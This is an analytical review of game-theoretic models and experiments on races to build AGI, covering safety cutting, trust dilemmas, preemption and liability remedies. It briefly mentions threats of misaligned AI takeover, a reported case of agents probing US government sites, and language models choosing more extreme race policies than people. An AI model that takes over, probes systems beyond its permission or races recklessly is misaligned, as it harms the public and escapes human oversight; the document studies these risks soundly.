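With private information, adding teams can instead lower the risk if skill matters enough. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

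Armstrong and colleagues conclude that getting groups to merge would usually be the most useful step. A merger removes a team before the race is decided, whereas a pivotal act removes the other teams only afterwards, so they all keep competing and cutting safety while the first AGI is being built.

### Luck, and a loser that is dangerous too

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, but luck plays a large part in real research. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add a number m that sets how decisive a lead is. A team that leads by d in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at m = 50 it gives more than 99%. The original model is the case where m is infinite.

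They find that races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, since rivals have little reason to cut safety when doing so hardly changes who wins. They also qualify the earlier finding about information. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but letting rivals see each other's capabilities as well adds risk only when races are highly decisive. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, it added risk only above about m = 6. Below that, it made the race safer because weak rivals could tell that they were too far behind.

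They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, than near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they had increased both spending and secrecy. If AGI development follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would help most early on and could become dangerous in the last stage.

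Two Cold War races illustrate how information can affect a race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which publicly showed its progress, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted that year of producing missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans couldn't check this. They mistakenly believed, as Ellsberg did, that they were behind, and built missiles as fast as they could. The examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not measure how much safety anyone gave up. Greater speed or spending is only indirect evidence of reduced safety.

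Another extension partly addresses the problem of the game ending too soon. A losing team may also run dangerous tests before the race is over, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions contribute to overall safety. Each team then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. With two teams, no information, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% in the original model to 75% if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. The extension still doesn't include projects that start after a team has won.

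A larger gap between competitors doesn't always make them safer. In the original model with public information, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back from deploying unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap raised the risk when the states were very hostile. A leader whose plans frighten a hostile rival may therefore get less safety from its lead than the original model predicts.

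### Models of competing companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the danger, because more of the total goes into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This supports the original finding that extra competitors usually make things worse, but with a different assumption about what firms give up for safety.

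Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons why a laboratory goes too fast: it is competing to be first, and it bears only part of the loss if its speed causes a catastrophe. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen for their joint benefit, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%.

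The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Most of the safety in this model comes from having more time. Gan calculates that making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the starting share, would lower the racing risk only from 75% to about 54%.

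The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but is not evidence that laboratories are in one. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the laboratories put that much computing power into research.

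Two of these newer models also seem to contradict the finding that information is dangerous. Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every discovery immediately. Publishing discoveries gives competitors the capability itself, so nobody can get ahead, whereas in the older model competitors learn only how capable the others are. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, so they would get only part of this benefit.

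The other exception is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms are in danger whenever the leader gets too far ahead of safety research. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's progress. Seeing that progress is more useful when a firm can speed up or slow down in response, as real laboratories can.

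In all these models, a disaster that hurts everyone still gives developers some reason for caution, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models when to deploy, the shared harm cancels out.

### Experiments with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. It analyses the choices of 338 volunteers recruited online, from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose between a safe option, which moved them forward one step, and an unsafe one, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units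 of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner that had made unsafe choices could lose all its earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers did not face this risk. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model that inspired this type of game, also puts the risk on the unsafe player alone. By contrast, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the Armstrong model hurts every firm equally.

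Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version after seeing how people had played.

The rules reward occasional unsafe choices, which helps explain why even a 90% maximum risk didn't deter people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize 90% of the time, for an average of about 99 units. A player who makes nine unsafe choices averages only about 12.

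The opponent's previous choice predicted behaviour better than the level of risk did. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round. This fits the idea that competitors copy each other's cuts to safety. But Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

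The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. When a player had made an unsafe choice in the previous round, the estimate was reversed, with more unsafe play from players who were ahead. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when players expect the winner to shut them down, because the winner could do nothing to the loser except take the prize.

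*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up, had leading language models play the same game and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising is closer to the real situation. Players act as company executives and government leaders while AI advances, and academics have been running and refining the game since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers reported that "a race dynamic generally emerges" between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. The game has no comparison group with less to fear from losing, so it can't show how much of this behaviour comes from fear and how much from the game's design.

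## When racing pays and when pausing pays

The models of lost safety start with teams that are already racing, but a government or a laboratory can decide not to race. The right choice depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes.

People who favour racing usually rank racing while the other side holds back as the best outcome, and holding back while the other side races as the worst. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, sums up their attitude as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this ranking as a prisoner's dilemma, then change one payoff at a time as they argue against it. The table gives the payoffs for one of two identical states, and only the order of the numbers within each row matters.

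| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| States can deter each other and cooperate | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for mutual racing because AGI could lead to several separate catastrophes. A misaligned system might take over, or whoever controls an aligned one might misuse it. A state might start a war to keep a rival from getting AGI. Many smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems until they couldn't take it back. Solving alignment removes only the danger of a misaligned takeover. If a race gave each of these five dangers an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would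 be about 23%.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research involves testing whether systems are dangerous, which helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when they are. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

These dangers make the dilemma worse but don't end it, because each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Doubts about decisive advantage then reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this result is fragile, because racing still never leaves a state worse off than holding back, and leaves it better off if its rival races.

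Only the last row is a trust dilemma, and it depends on raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation is feasible and valuable. A sceptic who thinks states can't cooperate will not accept the higher payoff. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached the same result with a weaker assumption. They lower the payoff for mutual racing because of the danger of catastrophe, but a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If they lowered the payoff for racing alone even slightly in the third row for this reason, it would be worse than mutual restraint.

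They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing gives the rival a reason to race too. Writing in 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight.

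### The trap in believing in a decisive advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. They suppose that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

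If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the leading state's project before it was finished. A rival that didn't understand the stakes would have no such reason, but then the leading state would have nobody to race against. The leading state could try to keep the project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leading state had no time to spare for safety.

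A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat the state that built it, if that state loses control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that people who believe AI could give a state a decisive advantage should consider it more likely than other people do. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. That would leave little time to find out whether existing methods of control still worked.

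Even if a state avoided both war and loss of control, its form of government might change. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. A country that raced to protect liberal democracy from an authoritarian rival could lose it at home, especially if it had built the system in a hurry and in secret.

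Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, they intend it to get 2 and the other to get 0, although their printed table swaps these two payoffs. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. With the final payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that threshold rises to 33%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they illustrate Katzke and Futerman's point that states need less trust, and less reliable inspections, when mutual restraint is much better than a race.

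Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational state could still race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It will then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, holding back would be safer. By contrast, when people discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint doesn't require governments to be that selfless.

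### Rulers and citizens

The argument depends on each state having a single set of preferences. Citizens may prefer that both countries hold back, while their rulers would rather race alone because they would control the resulting system. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger to the country could attract a president or party leader who expected to hold that power. If the rulers value racing alone even slightly more than mutual restraint, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if they believed the other country's promise to hold back.

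Rulers may also worry more about the next election than about a catastrophe after they leave office. And some governments don't believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that the dominant view in American politics is that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China, which is different from racing to superintelligence. A government with this view escapes the trap because it doesn't expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. But the companies it encourages might still build superintelligence by steadily improving their ordinary products.

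### How much risk makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), calculates how large the shared danger must be. In its model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. Each country chooses to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate at the expense of safety. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misaligned AI, misuse and conflict between great powers.

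If both hold back, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and pays c. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

For example, suppose the first country gets 100 and the second gets 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. Restraint is stable if the shared cost is more than 16.

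Abraham and colleagues summarise this as the risks having to outweigh the benefits of being first, but their formula sets a lower threshold. In the example, being first is worth 80 more than being second, and a loss of 17 from those risks is enough. The loss never has to exceed half the difference in value, because accelerating can raise a country's chance of being first by at most 50 percentage points.

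A country that expects the winner to shut down its AI industry has more to lose by coming second. Lowering the second country's payoff from 20 to −50 raises the threshold from 16 to 30. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country always benefits, so their examples don't cover this case.

Mutual acceleration is also always an equilibrium in this model, however large the shared cost is. If the other country is already accelerating, both will incur c anyway, so joining in adds nothing to that cost. The shared danger is then irrelevant to the decision, as it is in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

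They also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Each country can then agree to hold back as long as the other does, and accelerate for good if the other breaks the agreement. Take the earlier example with a shared cost of 12, which is too low to make restraint stable in a single round. Suppose each round before AGI brings a country 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 5 if it accelerates alone. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it about 70. If the chance is 90%, keeping it is worth about 60 and breaking it 63. The threat of retaliation works only if the game is likely enough to continue, so an agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may break down when it seems close.

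A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. It finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### A leader, a laggard and a 15% risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add an unequal start. A frontrunner and a laggard each either pause, which they treat as completely safe, or race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The result depends on four quantities:

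- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, with 0 for equal states.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe win by the rival is as good as one's own, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe is on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. It can be larger than 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how easily the laggard can win despite the gap.

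If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses shifts the gap by 0.15 in its favor. Suppose that Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. The frontrunner then has a 73% chance of winning if both pause or both race, and a 92% chance if it races alone. If the laggard races alone, it has a 62% chance of winning.

Now let C be 3. For a state that races, winning is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 on average. Losing to a state that raced is worth −0.45, because there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth −3. Combining these values with the chances of winning gives the following payoffs, with the frontrunner's first.

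| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard gets 0.27 from pausing and 0.25 from racing, so it slightly prefers to pause. The frontrunner also prefers to pause if the laggard does. But if either expects the other to race, it does better by racing too. The two are in a trust dilemma.

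If C is 2 instead, the laggard gets 0.34 from racing while the frontrunner pauses, so it no longer wants to pause. The frontrunner would still pause if the laggard did, but it races because it expects the laggard to race. Both end up worse off than if they had both paused. Only the laggard is tempted to break a mutual pause here, so an agreement would have to offer it something that the frontrunner doesn't need.

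Roussel and colleagues divide the combinations of Δ and C into four regions. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, two outcomes are stable, one where both pause and one where both race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Their appendix gives formulas for the costs at which each state changes its choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the borders fall at the following values of C.

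| Capability gap | Both race | Either both pause or both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the pressure to race is greatest when the gap between the two states is about 0.13, although they say it is greatest when the states are level. At a gap of 0.13, both states race unless C is above 3.1. The laggard can turn a probable loss into an even contest or better by racing, and the frontrunner is not far enough ahead to ignore that. When the frontrunner is further ahead, it can pause even if the laggard races.

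A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. At a gap of 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 2.8 to 1.7, and the cost at which both states are sure to pause from 4.3 to 2.7. A leader that credibly promised not to shut down its rival could therefore make the rival more willing to pause, even if neither thought catastrophe worse or more likely than before.

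More uncertainty has an even larger effect. With σ = 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same two borders fall to 1.2 and 1.4, because racing changes the odds less when luck plays a larger part. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their model, so σ works more like luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. So pausing can make sense even when the rival races, unlike in the RAND model. But Roussel and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues, assume the race ends with the first system. A unilateral pause achieves much less if the careless country still goes on to build its own superintelligence.

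The model also doesn't quite test a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and gets the winner's prize. A real moratorium might last for decades without a prize, so a government that wanted the technology soon would find it less attractive than the model's pause.

### What a government would have to believe

The choice of C involves a value judgement. With W = 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a government that considers subjugation as bad as extinction has C = 0. Katzke and Futerman assume governments of this kind, but such a government races in every row of the table above. For two equal states with σ = 0.1, such governments could sustain a mutual pause only if the risk from racing were at least about 50%, instead of 15%. Racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%, and only a risk that high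 would cancel the gain.

Katzke and Futerman might reply that a race also risks war and a coup, and that the combined risk could be that high. This is possible, but they don't estimate any of these risks. Their conclusion is much easier to defend if governments think that extinction is worse than defeat, or that defeat would leave them with something to lose.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% themselves. They point to surveys in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and to an earlier one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. But the surveys were about advanced AI in general, not about how much danger a race would add to a careful project. Changing the 15% also changes the speed of the race, because a racer gains 0.15 on the gap by taking a 15% risk. If racing carried a 5% risk and gained only 0.05,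 a mutual pause at a gap of 0.1 would become stable at a cost of about 4.8 instead of 2.8.

They also argue that governments are starting to think losing control of AI would do more harm than they once assumed. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, 61% of Americans said in a poll that AI threatens humanity's future, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks at a British summit. But a government can take a danger seriously and still think that losing to China would be worse. The Trump administration's plan to win the AI race is at least as good evidence as these examples of how Washington weighed the two dangers.

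The paper appeared in May 2026 as a preprint, before peer review. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and has campaigned since October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The thresholds follow from the paper's assumptions, so the affiliation matters mainly when judging those assumptions, especially the assumption that a pause removes all the risk.

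### What players do

These models calculate what rational states would do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did in 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually two states and two technology companies, developed AI over a series of turns. Each turn, every team chose how to direct its research and could take up to two other actions that it made up itself, in secret if it wished. A facilitator then decided what happened.

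The companies usually sided with their own governments, and the races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Cooperation was hard and usually came only after a government had nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

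A team that breaks an agreement may prefer to race alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or may think the other side is about to cheat, as in a trust dilemma. A facilitator who saw only the cheating couldn't tell which game the players thought they were in. In the online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players seemed to copy their opponents' risk-taking, which fits a trust dilemma somewhat better, though the players had only a small prize to lose.

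Teams in Intelligence Rising also often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Such ties fit poorly with any model in which exactly one state wins, and they make a decisive advantage less likely. But the game's designers decided how AI would advance, so these ties are weak evidence of how close a real race would be.

The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference sessions took place at effective altruism events, where many people already worried about AI catastrophes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Katzke and Futerman cite the game to support their claim that the losing side would attack, so the two papers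 are not fully independent evidence for that claim.

As they watched, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead directly to war, and more willing to accept that China might win, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to think that the best outcomes often require such agreements, in which each side promises to leave the other's government and values alone, whoever builds the most advanced AI first. Such a promise reduces what Roussel and colleagues call W.

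## Why greater shared danger may not stop a race

A worse catastrophe makes restraint easier when both sides might hold back, but it may make no difference if each side is certain that the other will go ahead. Suppose two developers each have an AGI ready to deploy, and each system has a 50% chance of working safely. The first to deploy a safe system gets a prize worth 10, and the other gets nothing. If a system fails, each developer loses 100 in the catastrophe, no matter who caused it.

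Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, and letting the rival deploy its equally risky system is worth −50. If neither ever deploys, both get 0, which is far better. But a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy can only choose between −45 and −50, so it deploys.

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change this. The two values become −495 and −500, which are still 5 apart, because the developer faces the same chance of the same loss either way. The difference of 5 is the expected value of a 50% chance of winning 10.

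This depends on the two systems being equally risky. If the rival's system would succeed 60% of the time, letting the rival deploy is worth −40, and the developer should wait. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, because with these chances the developer should wait if the loss from a catastrophe is more than 50 and deploy if it is less.

### Tan's model

The finance researcher David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out the general case for two countries that choose when to deploy AGI. The version he revised in May 2026 has five main quantities:

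- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- π is the chance that a system is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If one year of research brings it to 50%, two years bring it to 75% and three to 87.5%.
- S is the share of V that goes to the country that comes second. Tan expects it to be close to 0.
- D is what a catastrophe costs each country.
- I is what the first country spends on deployment.

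Leading (L) and following (F) are then worth

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D. To find the point at which a country doesn't mind whether it leads or follows, Tan sets L equal to F. The expected loss drops out of both sides, which leaves

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

A country deploys once the prize is worth more than this, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

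A country that asked only whether deployment was worthwhile would use a different threshold. L is above 0 only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and this threshold rises with D. In the "suicide region", Tan's term for the range between the two thresholds, a country deploys to avoid coming second although it expects to lose by deploying. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper threshold, so the region widens.

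Tan states the thresholds as values of the prize, but they are easier to understand as chances of success. The table assumes a prize of 10, a deployment cost of 1 and a payoff of zero for second place.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Fear of losing is enough to deploy | Deployment is worthwhile for the country that deploys | Deployment is worthwhile for both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
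| 10 | above 10% | above 55% | above 70% |
| 100 | above 10% | above 92% | above 96% |
| 1,000 | above 10% | above 99.1% | above 99.6% |

If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, each country will deploy a system with a 15% chance of success to beat the other, although it should want at least a 92% chance. The 92% threshold is higher because it includes the harm a failure would do to the rival, which a country ignores when it weighs only its own losses.

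Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. He values waiting at about 0 for a nuclear state, since its rival fears retaliation and waits too. With the opening numbers, a first strike with a 50% chance of disarming the enemy is worth −45, and a more destructive war would lower that value further. A nuclear war would hurt both sides, as an AGI catastrophe would, but its size affects the choice because Tan assumes that the rival will wait. In the AGI case, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because he assumes that the rival won't wait, on the grounds that nobody could retaliate against a country with a successful AGI.

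In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version for general readers, Tan writes that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. He also notes that the two countries sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of extinction. The cancellation effect would explain this, but disbelief in the warnings would explain it equally well, because a government that sees little danger would race anyway. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, September 2026) reported that President Trump considered fears about AI overblown.

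### A winner that shuts down its rival

In Tan's terms, a pivotal act that shuts down every rival project reduces S, the value of second place, to 0. If the winner also coerces the loser's government, S becomes negative.

If the developer in the opening example loses 10 when the rival wins safely, following is worth −55 instead of −50, so the advantage of being first doubles from 5 to 10. This loss can also undo the benefit of having a safer rival. Without it, when the rival's system had a 60% chance of success, following was worth −40 and the developer waited. With it, following is worth 0.6 × −10 − 0.4 × 100 = −46, so the developer deploys its own more dangerous system, which is worth −45.

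People who favour pivotal acts also tend to think that other developers are careless. Tan adds this belief to his model and finds that it increases the advantage of leading by the harm from a catastrophe (D) times the difference between the developer's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of success. He calls this increase the "saviour premium". If a developer gives its own system a 50% chance of success and its rival's 40%, the premium is 10 when D is 100, and 100 when D is 1,000. In this case a worse catastrophe makes the developer hurry more, so the developers most afraid of a disaster may hurry most.

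Two developers can each believe that the other is more careless, although at least one of them must be wrong. Tan reads statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk this way, since all three have justified building advanced AI partly by their distrust of someone else who would build it. The premium turns negative for a developer that thinks its rival is safer, the situation OpenAI's founders addressed in the Charter.

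### If the rival might wait

Abraham and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, model whether both countries will hold back, and find that enough shared danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan's result differs because Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy, so one country's restraint doesn't prevent the catastrophe.

The opening example can produce either result. If a developer is sure that its rival will never deploy, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −45, so it waits. If it thinks there is a chance q that the rival will never deploy, waiting is worth −50 × (1 − q), which is better than deploying if q is above 10%. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000, q only has to be above 1%. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint unless the rival is practically certain to deploy. The prospect of a shutdown discourages restraint. If it makes second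 place worth −10, q has to be above 18% instead of 10%.

Tan could reply that mutual waiting won't last. Safety research keeps improving both systems, and once one of them has more than about a 91% chance of success, its owner gains by deploying even if the rival would have waited. Each developer then wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier and earlier until they are back in the suicide region.

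That reply works best if a rival can deploy almost immediately. Suppose both systems have an 80% chance of success, the rival will deploy in a month, and another month of research raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Deploying now is worth −12 and letting the rival deploy next month is worth −19, so the developer deploys now. But if the catastrophe is worth −1,000, the values are −192 and −190, and it is better to let the rival win, because the extra month of safety research is worth more than the chance of the prize. Tan doesn't model such delays. He gets his thresholds by comparing leading and following at a single moment, and leaves the best time to deploy for later research.

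If racing makes opponents more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a government that accepts Tan's assumption may help make it true. There is also evidence that a slower leader would slow its followers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American laboratories held each new model back for six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from it. Cutting American computing power would reduce the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

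This makes a modest delay look acceptable, but the time available is still limited. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. In the example, this is an attempt to raise q.

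### Making the first country pay

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and wants to change the payoffs. His first remedy is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe AGI. Because the rival doesn't share this cost, it doesn't cancel out as shared damage does. He calculates that if second place is worth nothing, each country will wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together if the liability is twice the damage a catastrophe would do to each country. If that damage is 100, the liability is 200.

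Smaller amounts would also have a large effect. Tan says eliminating the suicide region takes 2D, but by his own definition D is enough, since the second D only accounts for the rival's losses. Preventing the deployment in the opening example takes just over 10, because a 50% chance of paying 10 cancels the advantage of being first.

No court would be left to collect payment after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Tan therefore wants developers to pay in advance, into an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit the money if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong.

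The deposit solves the problem of collecting a penalty, but developers lose it for deploying uncertified systems, whereas the penalty in his formula is for deploying unsafe ones. If an inspector wrongly certifies a dangerous system, its developer faces no extra penalty for deploying it. The remedy therefore depends on the accuracy of the inspector's test, and nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether a very capable system is aligned.

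Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks partial deposits would still help. A developer can't tell beforehand whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or an unsurvivable one, so a penalty aimed at survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of unsurvivable ones. But he admits that a leader might give up its deposit in return for total dominance.

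It's harder to see how liability could bind states. The American and Chinese governments could each seize deposits from their own companies, but the players in Tan's model are countries, with no regulator above them. Each could hold a deposit from the other, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage could take its money back. If only one country imposed liability, its developers would have a reason to wait while foreign ones went ahead, and in Tan's model the world would be no safer. Liability looks much more useful for a race between companies under one government.

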